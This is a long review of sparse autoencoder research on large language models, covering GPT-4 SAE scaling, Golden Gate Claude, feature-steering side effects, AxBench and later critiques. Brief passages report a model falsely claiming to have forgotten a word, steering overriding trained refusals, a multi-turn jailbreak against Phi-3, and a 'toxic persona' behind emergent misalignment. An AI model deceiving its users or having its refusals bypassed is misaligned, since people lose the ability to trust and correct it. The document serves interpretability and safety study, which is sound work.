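### What the scaling law predicts

Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of different sizes on GPT-4 until the error had almost stopped falling. They then fitted a formula for the final error *L*, given the number of features *n* and the number active on each token, *k*:

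L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k ln k + β_n ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

The fitted constants are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. The error is normalized so that always guessing the average activation gives 1 and a perfect reconstruction gives 0.

The second term doesn't contain *n*, which means that adding features can never reduce it. With *k* = 128, the formula simplifies to:

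L ≈ 2.14 × n^(−0.221) + 0.177

| Features | Part that shrinks with size | Part that does not | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^20 (about 1 million) | 0.100 | 0.177 | 0.277 |
| 2^24 (about 17 million) | 0.054 | 0.177 | 0.231 |
| 2^30 (about 1 billion) | 0.022 | 0.177 | 0.199 |
| 2^40 (about 1 trillion) | 0.005 | 0.177 | 0.182 |

Increasing the number of features from 1 million to 17 million lowers the predicted error from about 0.28 to 0.23, of which about 0.18 does not depend on the number of features. The number of tokens needed to finish training grew roughly as *n* to the power 0.65, where *n* is the number of features, so sixteen times as many features need about six times as much data. Together, these increases require about a hundred times the compute for a 17% reduction in error. Raising the number of active features, *k*, from 32 to 256 lowers the fixed part of the error only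 slightly, from 0.20 to 0.17.

If the formula holds, making SAEs larger would not be enough to explain all the variance in GPT-4's activations. Even a trillion features would leave 18% unexplained. But the published plot of the fit covers only SAEs with fewer than a million features, so every row of the table is an extrapolation. The 16-million-feature SAE could not serve as a check because the team ran short of compute before its training had converged. Gao and colleagues also fitted a separate formula to the best error achievable with a given amount of compute, which levels off at 0.09, half as high. Even by that formula, an SAE trained with as much compute as GPT-4's entire pretraining would have an error of about 0.15.

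The team had not expected the error to have a floor, since a large enough SAE can in theory reconstruct anything, but the formulas fitted much better with one. They suspected that part of each activation is noise with no structure to learn. In a test on purely random data, the error fell extremely slowly as the SAE grew, with an exponent of −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for GPT-2 small's activations. A mixture of structured and random parts could therefore produce a curve that seems to level off. If the remaining error is noise, researchers lose nothing by leaving it out. However, the team also considered that activations might contain other kinds of structure, in which case this kind of SAE may be unable, at any practical size, to efficiently capture some of what GPT-4 represents.

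The author who answered questions on LessWrong took that possibility seriously, saying that SAEs might not efficiently capture concepts that a model arranges in a circle, and that SAEs on the residual stream were "not exactly the right thing" for tracing a model's computations. The author was fairly optimistic about the engineering needed to scale up a method once researchers trusted it, and hoped the new recipe would help researchers "bump into the limitations faster".

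OpenAI trained SAEs on a series of models built like GPT-4 but with less compute, holding *k* at 32. On larger models, an SAE needed more features to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as features were added. An SAE big enough for GPT-4 would probably be too small for a larger successor.

### Four measures of quality

An SAE could reconstruct activations perfectly and still explain nothing if it had unlimited features, only one active at a time, and gave each possible activation its own feature. Gao and colleagues therefore used four measures besides reconstruction error, mostly on GPT-2 small.

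*Probe loss* tests whether an SAE has learned concepts that people would expect. The team assembled 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying the sentiment of a review, the language of a text or the occupation of a famous person. For each task, they fitted a simple classifier to every feature separately and recorded the best result. On GPT-4, the scores improved during training even though the SAE was trained without labels. For the largest SAE, the improvement began only after about 10 billion tokens. The features also scored better than individual dimensions of the residual stream, but that is an easy test to pass. The team cautioned that the measure relies on strong assumptions about which concepts are natural.

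*Explainability* measures whether a short description of a feature has both high recall, meaning it covers most of the cases in which the feature is active, and high precision, meaning the feature is active in most of the cases it covers. Gao and colleagues warned that the describe-and-predict method, which Anthropic used on Claude, depends mostly on recall. The method had given a high score to a description that covered every use of "stop", although the feature responded only to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". Such mistakes become more serious as SAEs grow and features become more specific. This weakens Anthropic's comparison between random features and neurons, although Anthropic tested the neurons the same way.

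Checking precision with GPT-4 would have cost too much, so the team used a cheaper program that describes each feature as a set of short word patterns with blanks. The patterns had 97% precision and 56% recall for one published feature, but only about 5% on both measures for another. Features were generally easier to describe in SAEs that had more features and fewer active at once.

Gao and colleagues then replaced every feature's activation in GPT-2 small with the value its description predicted, and ran the rest of the model. In the best case, the model predicted text better than a program that looks only at the previous token, but they reported that the descriptions failed to account for most of what the SAE had captured. The descriptions can express only very simple patterns, so this result may be due more to the descriptions than to the features.

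*Ablation sparsity* measures how narrowly a feature affects a language model's output. If the model's computations are sparse, removing one feature should change its predictions for only a few tokens. The team removed features one at a time and measured how widely the changes spread over the vocabulary and the next few positions. The effective share of predictions affected was 10% to 14%, compared with 60% for a dimension of the residual stream. A completely random change would give an effective share of about 64%.

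The three measures generally improved as SAEs gained features, but sparsity affected them differently. Raising *k* made features harder to describe with word patterns, but it improved the probe scores and made the effects of removing a feature more concentrated. At *k* = 512, close to GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, these gains reversed and many features were active much of the time.

The fourth measure, *downstream loss*, produced the paper's most important result.

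### Two verdicts on the same SAE

Downstream loss measures how much worse a model predicts text from the SAE's reconstructions than from its own activations. Researchers usually report it as the percentage of prediction loss recovered, where 0% means the model does as badly as it would with those activations set to zero. By this measure, OpenAI's largest SAE scored 98.2%.

Gao and colleagues put that figure in a footnote because they thought it was misleading. Setting the residual stream to zero ruins a model's predictions, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Suppose a model's loss is normally 2.00, 12.00 with the stream set to zero, and 2.18 with the SAE in place. The score is (12.00 − 2.18) / (12.00 − 2.00), or 98.2%. But language models improve so slowly with additional compute that a rise of 0.18 could cancel the gains from most of the model's training compute.

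OpenAI's researchers preferred to estimate how much compute it would take to train an ordinary model that predicts text as well as the model running on the SAE's reconstructions. For GPT-4, this was 10% of the compute used to pretrain it. *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, listed this result prominently among the work's limitations.

The figure does not mean the SAE found a tenth of GPT-4's concepts, since nobody knows how concepts relate to compute. It also comes from replacing activations at just one layer. The measure is hard for most outside researchers to use because, unlike OpenAI, they did not have the required family of similar models trained with different amounts of compute.

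Still, 10% is a better guide than 98.2% to how complete the SAE was. A researcher looking for a profanity feature can tolerate a large loss of information if the SAE captured profanity. But anyone who hopes, as Elhage and colleagues did, to rule out deliberate deception with a full list of features might need the information that the SAE missed. OpenAI estimated that a full map of a leading model's concepts might require billions or trillions of features, which would be challenging even with the improved method.

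Some of the features the SAE found in GPT-4 responded to the same concept in several languages, or to technical ideas such as rings in algebra. One responded to statements that people and things are flawed. But many features had no clear pattern, or were also active on text unrelated to their apparent meaning. Gao and colleagues said that a large share of randomly chosen activations, especially in GPT-4, still did not fit a single meaning.

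### How independent was the confirmation?

OpenAI's results showed that Anthropic's success did not depend on anything peculiar to Claude. OpenAI trained a very large SAE on GPT-4, using its own code and a different way of enforcing sparsity, and also found smooth scaling and at least some readable features.

OpenAI's project drew on Anthropic's work, though. Its baseline SAE came from Bricken and colleagues, and its approach to measuring loss against compute followed Anthropic's April 2024 notes. The auxiliary loss resembled "ghost grads", a remedy for dead features that Anthropic had described in January. Trenton Bricken commented on a draft, and OpenAI's researchers thanked Chris Olah, Adly Templeton and others at Anthropic for discussions. Both teams also assumed that they should look for a sparse code of directions. Their agreement is good evidence that the engineering works on large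 models, but much weaker evidence that Claude and GPT-4 compute with these features, which researchers later tested more directly.

OpenAI released more of its work than Anthropic had: its training code, a full set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, and a website for browsing features from both GPT-2 small and GPT-4. Because GPT-2 small's weights were already public, outsiders could repeat much of the work on that model and build on it. For GPT-4, they could look at examples of text that activated a feature, but they could not run new experiments without the model. Gao and colleagues later published the paper at ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference.

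### What became of the team

The paper came from the interpretability group of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which no longer existed when the paper appeared. OpenAI had set up Superalignment in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems far more intelligent than people, and had promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team and are among the paper's authors, both left in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned the remaining 25 or so people, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024).

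Six people familiar with the team told Kahn, of *Fortune*, that it never received anything close to the promised 20% and managers repeatedly refused its requests for more processors. Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Kahn did not connect the shortage to particular projects, so it may or may not explain why the largest SAE's training stopped early. OpenAI said it was integrating Superalignment's work more deeply into its research teams, a change that had begun weeks before, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024).

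The interpretability work continued after the breakup, but not all of its researchers stayed. In August 2024, Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* listed Jeffrey Wu, who had managed the project's core researchers, among those who had left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Goldman that only about 16 of some 30 people working on long-term AI safety remained, and that some of those 16 had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. Wu later coauthored *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field that lists his affiliation as Anthropic.

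Leo Gao and Tom Dupré la Tour stayed at OpenAI, which was still using SAEs a year later. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied why training GPT-4o on bad advice about a narrow subject, such as car maintenance, can make it malicious in general. They compared the activations of 2.1 million SAE features before and after this training, then tested the 1,000 most promising by steering the model with them. Adding the direction of one feature, which they named "toxic persona", made the original model malicious, and subtracting it in the retrained models suppressed the behavior. Their SAE was useful even though it had only about an eighth as many features as the one for GPT-4.

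Gao later turned to a different approach. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models in which nearly all the weights, the connections between units, were zero. On simple programming tasks, the parts of these models needed for each task were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same prediction loss. To explain the change, they argued that when researchers learn a sparse description of an ordinary model and then trace the model's computations, their findings may partly reflect the description they chose. Weight-sparse models are extremely inefficient, however, and the researchers thought them unlikely ever to match the most capable models. To connect their small models with existing ones, they trained translators between the activations of the two, and noted that each translator can be regarded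 as a kind of sparse autoencoder.

OpenAI has since also looked outside the company for interpretability. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that Sam Altman and other leaders held talks with Goodfire, an interpretability startup, in the summer of 2026. At the time, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organizations that would examine its models and safeguards from within the company.

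## Golden Gate Claude, and how well feature steering works

A feature could respond reliably to the Golden Gate Bridge and still have no effect on what the model writes. Templeton and colleagues tested for an effect with feature steering. They held, or "clamped", one feature at a chosen value while Sonnet ran and looked at how its answers changed. Anthropic put one steered version of Sonnet, Golden Gate Claude, online for anyone to try. Later tests found that steering often has side effects and that telling a model what to do usually works better.

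### How clamping works

The team intervened at Sonnet's middle layer, where they had trained the SAE. At each token, they used the SAE to split the activation **x** into the reconstruction **x̂** and the reconstruction error **e**. They replaced one feature's activation with a value of their choice, recomputed the reconstruction, added the error back unchanged and passed the result to the remaining layers. If they clamp feature *j* to the value α, the new activation is:

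**x′** = **x̂** − f_j(**x**) **d**_j + α **d**_j + **e**

Since **x̂** and **e** add up to the original activation, this simplifies to:

**x′** = **x** + (α − f_j(**x**)) **d**_j

The reconstruction cancels out, so whatever the SAE fails to capture doesn't degrade the activation here. The rest of the model receives its usual activation plus a multiple of one feature's direction.

In the Golden Gate Bridge example above, the activation was (2.1, 1.2, 1.5), the bridges feature had an activation of 2.0, and the reconstruction error was (0.1, 0, −0.1). Suppose the bridges feature's highest activation in the training data was 3, and a researcher clamps the feature to ten times that, or 30. The new reconstruction is 30 × (1, 0, 0) + 2.0 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (30, 1.2, 1.6). Adding the error gives (30.1, 1.2, 1.5), which is the original activation plus 28 along the bridges direction. At a token in a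 recipe, where the feature is inactive, the same clamp adds the full 30.

Templeton and colleagues clamped features at every token, so the clamps affected how Sonnet processed the user's question as well as how it wrote the answer. They set each clamp to a multiple of the feature's maximum activation in the SAE's training data, mostly between −10 and 10. A negative multiple sets the activation below zero, which the encoder can never do.

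To get interesting results from steering, Anthropic's researchers usually had to set a feature's activation outside the range they had observed in the data. They suspected this was because related features normally activate together, and they were changing only one. At around 100 times the observed maximum, in either direction, Sonnet typically broke down and might repeat a single token indefinitely.

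### What clamped features did to Sonnet

Setting the bridge feature to 10 times its maximum activation made Sonnet begin to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Setting the transit infrastructure feature to 5 times its maximum made Sonnet mention a bridge in an answer that would not otherwise have included one.

Other clamps changed how Sonnet interpreted a problem. The team asked it for the output of a short program that multiplied 1 by 2. With the addition feature at 5 times its maximum, Sonnet answered 3 and explained that the function returned the sum of its inputs. They also clamped the code error feature to −5 on a program with a misspelled variable, and Sonnet predicted the output the program would have produced without the mistake. When they added a marker for a new line of code, Sonnet rewrote the function correctly, although this depended on the details of the prompt. Steering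 could also override refusals Anthropic had trained into the model.

As in the one-layer model, clamping a feature produced output that matched its label, even in contexts where the feature was normally inactive. The team had based the labels only on the text that activated each feature. Templeton and colleagues called this compelling evidence that their interpretations reflected how the model uses the features. It is better evidence than a list of activating texts, but the team selected successful examples and did not report how often clamping failed.

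### Twenty-four hours on claude.ai

On May 23, 2024, two days after the paper came out, Anthropic opened a steered version of Claude to the public for 24 hours. Visitors to claude.ai could click a Golden Gate logo to talk to it. Anthropic warned them that it might behave in unexpected and "even jarring" ways.

Golden Gate Claude mentioned the bridge in most of its replies, even when it wasn't relevant. If a user asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. When users asked what it imagined it looked like, it usually described the bridge. Many people found the conversations hilarious and shared them on social media.

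Anthropic said it wanted the demo to show people the impact that interpretability research could have. It said that being able to find and alter features made it more confident that it was beginning to understand how language models work. It described the steering as a "precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations, unlike a system prompt, which would have told Claude to pretend to be a bridge, or fine-tuning, which would have used more training data to change its behavior.

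In the demo, Anthropic changed the model's activations along one direction, and the model became preoccupied with the subject that direction was supposed to represent. This is good evidence that the direction causally affects what Claude writes about, but much weaker evidence that it captures everything Claude knows about the bridge. A direction that captured only part of the concept could also make the model talk about it constantly.

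The demo also doesn't show that steering has precise effects. The intervention used only a single direction, but it changed answers about love stories and pocket money. Nobody had yet measured what else it changed, such as whether the steered model had lost knowledge or reasoning ability.

A researcher could also have made a model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge without an SAE, by building a steering vector from sentences about the bridge and sentences about other things. Earlier researchers had built one in much the same way from "Anger" and "Calm".

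Templeton and colleagues had tried a small comparison of this kind. For each of seven cases in which feature steering had worked, they built a steering vector, mostly from the same one or two examples they had used to find the feature, and adjusted its strength by hand. In two cases, including one about gender bias, the vectors worked about as well as the features. In the other five, including secrecy, sycophancy and code errors, only the features worked.

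This comparison favored features because the team chose cases where features had already succeeded, and because a vector built from one or two examples is likely to contain much that is unrelated to the concept. The team acknowledged that other methods might do as well or better with more examples. They expected features to be useful mainly for revealing directions that nobody had thought to look for.

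In one example, when a user told Sonnet to forget a word, it would falsely claim to have done so. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before it answered. When the team clamped this feature to twice its maximum, Sonnet revealed the word and explained that it could not really forget. The team noted that they might not have thought to look for this feature in advance. But clamping a second feature, for openness and honesty, also produced a truthful answer, and that feature would have been an obvious choice.

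### Side effects in Claude

Anthropic tested steering more systematically in *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024), which examined 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political views. The researchers steered with each feature at strengths from −20 to 20. To see whether steering damaged the model, they tested it on MMLU, a set of questions on many academic subjects, and PubMedQA, a set on medical research. They measured social bias with a third set, BBQ, and political leanings with multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration.

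For all 29 features, steering strengths between −5 and 5 had relatively little effect on test accuracy. Outside this range, accuracy fell sharply, and at extreme values the model could become unusable. If the units are the same as in the May paper, the clamp that made Sonnet say it was the Golden Gate Bridge was twice the upper limit of this range.

Even within the usable range, features often affected topics other than their own. When the researchers raised a feature for discussions of gender bias from −5 to 5, the model's gender bias score rose by 10%, but its age bias score rose by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, but it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%. A feature about immigration changed those answers by only 3.9%.

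The gender bias feature shows another problem with labels. Someone hoping to reduce bias might have turned up a feature for bias awareness, which would have made the score worse. The researchers pointed out that they had identified features by the contexts that activate them, and that those contexts need not match a feature's effects on the output.

Two features, one for neutrality and impartiality and the other for considering multiple perspectives, gave more encouraging results. Turning up either one tended to reduce bias in all nine of BBQ's categories. At a strength of 5, the multiple perspectives feature reduced the overall bias score by about 3%, age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, without lowering accuracy on BBQ. The neutrality feature may have lowered accuracy slightly.

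The study covered 29 features out of millions, and its measurements were noisy because the researchers sampled only ten answers to each question. They applied steering to the user's question as well as the answer, which may have caused some of the side effects. In a preliminary comparison, changing the prompt had comparable side effects. Even so, the side effects of steering are hard to reconcile with the word "surgical". Anthropic concluded that steering might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes, and that anyone deploying a steered model would have to evaluate it carefully.

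### Making a model refuse

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, most of them from Microsoft, found larger drawbacks when they used steering as a safety measure. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), they tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse more harmful requests. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features and recorded which were active while the model refused to write a manual for making a firebomb. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens. They clamped candidates from these to a high value, tested them on 250 other prompts, and chose the feature that increased refusals most consistently.

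They compared clamping the feature at 10 and at 12 with a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before answering. These values are the feature's actual activations, not multiples of its maximum. The refusal rates below come from WildGuard, a collection of safe and unsafe prompts, many of them adversarial. GSM8K is a set of school math problems.

| Method | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
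|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

Steering made the model much more likely to refuse unsafe prompts, but at the higher setting the model also refused most safe ones. It lost more than half its accuracy on mathematics problems that had nothing to do with safety. The model never refused a question on the academic tests, so excessive caution does not explain the lower scores. The SAE's imperfect reconstruction does not explain them either, because the researchers added the reconstruction error back, as Anthropic had. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that features involved in refusal may be more entangled with the model's general abilities than people had thought.

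In a separate test, an attacker tried to wear down the model's resistance over several turns. These attacks succeeded 56% of the time against the ordinary model, 33% against the model with the stronger clamp and 29% against the model with the system prompt. The system prompt gave slightly better protection on average, with almost no loss of accuracy. The main results come from one feature in one small model, but they clearly show steering achieving its goal while reducing accuracy too much to be practical.

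### AxBench

The largest comparison of steering methods, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025), tested SAE features against prompting, fine-tuning and simpler ways of finding a direction. It used the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2, and the SAEs that Google DeepMind had published for them. It tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in each model. The concepts came from automatically generated labels for the SAEs' own features.

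For each concept, the steered model responded to ten ordinary instructions, such as a request for advice. Another language model scored each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a response with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, so a model that talks about a bridge but ignores the instruction scores zero. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the one that scored best on half of the instructions and reported its score on the other half.

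| Method | How it works | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A language model writes an instruction to include the concept | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Fine-tuning trains a small set of added weights on example responses | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Training finds one direction that both detects and steers | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | The average activation without the concept is subtracted from the average with it | 0.239 |
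| SAE feature | The feature's direction is added to the activation | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | A classifier's direction is added to the activation | 0.098 |

Prompting performed best by a wide margin. Difference in means, perhaps the simplest way to find a direction, also beat the SAE features, but by much less. Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1, cost less than a cent per concept to train on 144 examples, so an expensive SAE was unnecessary for a concept chosen in advance.

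Apart from ReFT-r1, every method that steered by adding a direction scored below 0.25, including SAE features. The results therefore count against this kind of steering in general as much as against SAEs. They also suggest that prompting is the better choice for someone who just wants a model to behave differently.

The benchmark also tested whether each method could detect a concept in text, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SAE features scored 0.695 and difference in means scored 0.942. A feature that is good at detecting a concept is not necessarily good at making the model produce it. When the researchers used labeled examples to choose the best feature for each concept, the SAE's detection score rose to 0.917, but its steering score fell slightly, to 0.157.

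Every concept came from the label of an SAE feature, which put SAEs at a disadvantage when a label was wrong. The SAE then had to steer toward a concept its feature didn't represent, while the other methods could learn the concept from new examples. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the labels tended to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts, and that this was at least partly responsible for the SAEs' poor performance.

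They had also steered differently from Anthropic. In their main tests, they added a fixed amount of the feature's direction, regardless of the feature's current activation. When they tried clamping, as Anthropic had, the average score fell from 0.165 to 0.088. This is puzzling, because the two methods are identical wherever the feature is inactive. One possible explanation is that their formula for clamping subtracts the encoder's raw weighted sum and omits the step that sets inactive features to zero. If their code does the same, even a weak clamp would change the activation at nearly every token. That would fit their observation that very weak clamps affected the model in much the same way as strong ones.

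Clamping also scored about twice as high on the larger model as on the smaller one, so the result may not apply to a model like Claude. An open attempt to recreate Golden Gate Claude, using Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and the Eiffel Tower instead of the bridge, found the opposite of AxBench. Clamping made the model mention the tower more often than adding did, without making it less fluent.

### Wrong features or wrong labels?

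Several groups replied that AxBench had used the wrong features. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (May 2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov distinguished input features, which detect patterns in the text, from output features, which affect what the model writes next. A feature in an early layer of Gemma 2 responded to the word "primary". Turning it up had no useful effect, and eventually the model started repeating "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature in a later layer promoted words for hair, and at a suitable strength the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

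To find output features, the researchers multiply a feature's direction by the matrix that converts Gemma's final activations into predictions. This gives a list of the tokens the feature should promote. They then turn the feature up while Gemma processes the neutral phrase "In my experience," and check whether those tokens become more likely. The test takes one run of the model and requires no examples of the concept.

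Few features scored highly as both input and output features. Input features were most common in the first half of the model and output features in the last third. O'Brien and colleagues had steered at the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini because SAE training worked best there, so a later layer might have given them better results. Gemma's features tended to score poorly on both measures in the middle layers, where Anthropic had found the bridge feature in Claude.

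Arad and colleagues then repeated AxBench's steering test on the larger Gemma model, discarding features with low output scores.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues, unfiltered | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues, strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, as reported in AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
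| Prompting, as reported in AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

With the strictest filter, SAE features scored about three times as high as in AxBench and came close to LoRA. But the middle rows show that better selection accounts for only part of the improvement. At layer 31, most of the improvement appeared before Arad and colleagues filtered any features, so it must have come from other differences in how they ran the test. The filtered scores also leave out concepts whose features didn't pass the filter, whereas the scores for LoRA and prompting cover all 500. A user who wants one of those concepts would have to find another feature or use another method.

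Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, blamed the features' labels more than the features themselves. They made new labels from the subject tags that users give posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. For example, they labeled a feature "baseball" if it was active mostly on posts with that tag. For each of 11 sites, they kept up to 50 of the best matches between features and tags, and they tuned the steering strength separately for each feature.

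At several of the sites, the relabeled features performed about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though prompting still did better overall. The gap between steering and prompting mostly closed on the measure of whether the concept appeared in the response. Jørgensen and Hansen also used Arad and colleagues' output score to select features, but dropping that step made little difference. This suggests that many SAE features influence the output as their labels predict when the labels are right.

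Their test was also easier in some ways. They kept only the best matches, and common subjects such as baseball are simpler than many of AxBench's concepts, which is probably why prompting improved too. Their method also requires labeled data, and one of the main attractions of SAEs was that they didn't need any.

Jørgensen and Hansen did not recommend steering for products. They called it "*controlled* damage" to the model, and thought it more useful in research, where it can confirm that a label describes what a feature does. OpenAI had already used steering this way in its work on GPT-4o.

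Feature splitting may also explain why a single feature often steers poorly, since the feature may represent only part of the concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the usual method, choosing the features most strongly correlated with a behavior, did not give the best steering. Features whose directions were similar to that of a linear probe often worked about as well, so the paper proposes adding these related features to the selection. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, however, steering with eight tower features across four layers was only marginally better than using one.

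### Finding the right strength

Even for a well-chosen feature, the range of usable strengths can be narrow. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, the main feature's maximum activation was 4.77. Anthropic's clamps of 5 to 10 times the maximum would correspond to strengths of about 24 to 48, but Llama almost always produced gibberish at strengths above 20. The best strength was about twice the maximum, making the added vector roughly half as long as a typical activation vector at that layer.

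The right strength also depended on the question. At strength 8, Llama answered "Who are you?" by describing itself as a large metal structure, but steering had no obvious effect on its answer to a request for business ideas. At 11, it worked the tower into its business ideas but answered the first question with repetitive nonsense. At the best overall setting, the steered model scored 0.44 on a test modeled on AxBench, while an ordinary Llama told to mention the tower scored 1.67. It is unclear why Claude stayed coherent under much stronger clamps. Claude was probably a much larger model, and Anthropic may have picked an unusually suitable feature.

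Researchers normally find the right strength by trial and error, which is slow if they want to use many features. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict it from the SAE alone. They measured how closely each feature's direction aligned with those of its neighbors, and found that this partly predicted how much steering the feature needed to produce a fixed effect. The strongest rank correlation had a magnitude of 0.546, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. On Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, the measurements helped identify which features could steer the model at all, but not how strongly to apply them.

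## Three views of what the 2024 results established

By the summer of 2024, Anthropic had trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI had trained them on GPT-4, and both had found features that people could interpret. Most researchers accepted this but disagreed about how much it mattered. Chris Olah, who guided Anthropic's research, believed the results had removed the main obstacle to understanding large models. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, thought Anthropic had overstated the significance of a collection of attractive examples. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of the year working on SAEs and came to see them as one tool among several, which should be judged by how well it works on practical problems.

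### An obstacle removed

In The New York Times' *A.I.’s Black Boxes Just Got a Little Less Mysterious*, published the same day as the Claude paper, Olah said that many challenges remained but "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock".

Olah explained his thinking in "The Next Five Hurdles", a note in the July 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. A year earlier, he would have called superposition the most important open problem in the field. It often kept researchers from starting on other problems, because it is hard to study how a model combines concepts without being able to separate them. He thought the field had since made very significant progress on superposition, and he credited papers by OpenAI and by Cunningham and colleagues, along with two by Anthropic.

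He then listed five further hurdles, and then the final challenge of understanding the network. Problems still open that summer included features too rare for an SAE to find, concepts spread over several layers, and superposition in attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. Researchers also had to work out how to use millions of interpretable features to understand the whole model.

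Olah was optimistic because few people had worked on the remaining problems, so some of them might turn out to be easy. They also didn't hold up work on one another, as superposition had, so different groups could work on them at the same time. But he said in TIME's 2024 profile *Chris Olah* that while really understanding these systems might let researchers distinguish models that are safe from those that "just appear safe", this would take a lot of progress.

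Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saw the results as part of a longer history. He wrote in April 2025 that for decades the conventional wisdom was that neural networks were inscrutable black boxes. Even an incomplete catalogue of millions of features was a big surprise to someone who had expected to find nothing readable inside a commercial model. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his commentary on the paper, *I Am the Golden Gate Bridge* (2024), that a team has to train an SAE only once per model and that the searches afterward usually take little compute.

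Readers who defended the paper on the forum LessWrong also argued that only a large laboratory could have run the experiment. Before May 2024, people could reasonably have guessed that SAEs would work worse on large models, or that they would work better because a larger model has more room and needs less superposition. Independent researchers could test other properties of SAEs on small models, but they could not settle which guess was right. The defenders added that eye-catching results were valuable because they build excitement about interpretability.

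The argument about scale is sound, and it justifies Anthropic's choice of experiment. It also implies that Sonnet was the most important model for the other experiments, which only Anthropic could run on it because its weights were private.

Olah's claim about superposition is harder to assess. An SAE might produce readable features from a large model even if the model does not use those features in its own computation. Passing GPT-4's activations through OpenAI's largest SAE also lost enough information that GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Olah's word "progress" is fair, and he did not say that anyone had solved the problem.

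### Casper's ten predictions

On May 5, 2024, Casper published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper, each with a probability. The paper came out sixteen days later, and Casper (2024) checked it against his list in *EIS XIII: Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May 2024*.

| | Prediction | Probability | Did the paper do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People look at the inputs that activate features and judge whether they make sense | 99% | Yes |
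| 2 | The team picks features that look interpretable and turns them up or down | 95% | Yes |
| 3 | A hand-picked example shows that SAEs could help with a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| 4 | Fine-tuning a model through its SAE beats standard methods such as LoRA | 20% | No |
| 5 | Running a model through its SAE removes harmful abilities that the SAE never saw in training | 20% | No |
| 6 | The team finds and fixes a harmful behavior that was in the SAE's training data, and does so competitively | 25% | No |
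| 7 | The team finds and fixes a fault that was not in that data | 5% | No |
| 8 | High reconstruction error reveals unusual events, such as a user tricking the model into misbehaving | 15% | No |
| 9 | Training with disturbed SAE features makes a model more robust | 10% | No |
| 10 | The team makes arbitrary edits to the model, not ones chosen to suit the features | 5% | No |

Everything that Casper had thought more likely than not happened, and nothing else did. He also scored the paper against his expectations. For a prediction with probability *p*, the paper gained 1 − *p* if it did what he had predicted and lost *p* if it did not:

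score = (0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20) − (0.20 + 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05) = −0.74

Casper's probabilities add up to 3.74 expected accomplishments, and the paper delivered three. He concluded that it had underperformed his expectations, but the shortfall is small. If the predictions were independent, then by his estimates there was about a one-in-three chance that none of the last seven would come true. One more success would have raised the score to +0.26. The total also depends on how much work a team decides to put into one paper.

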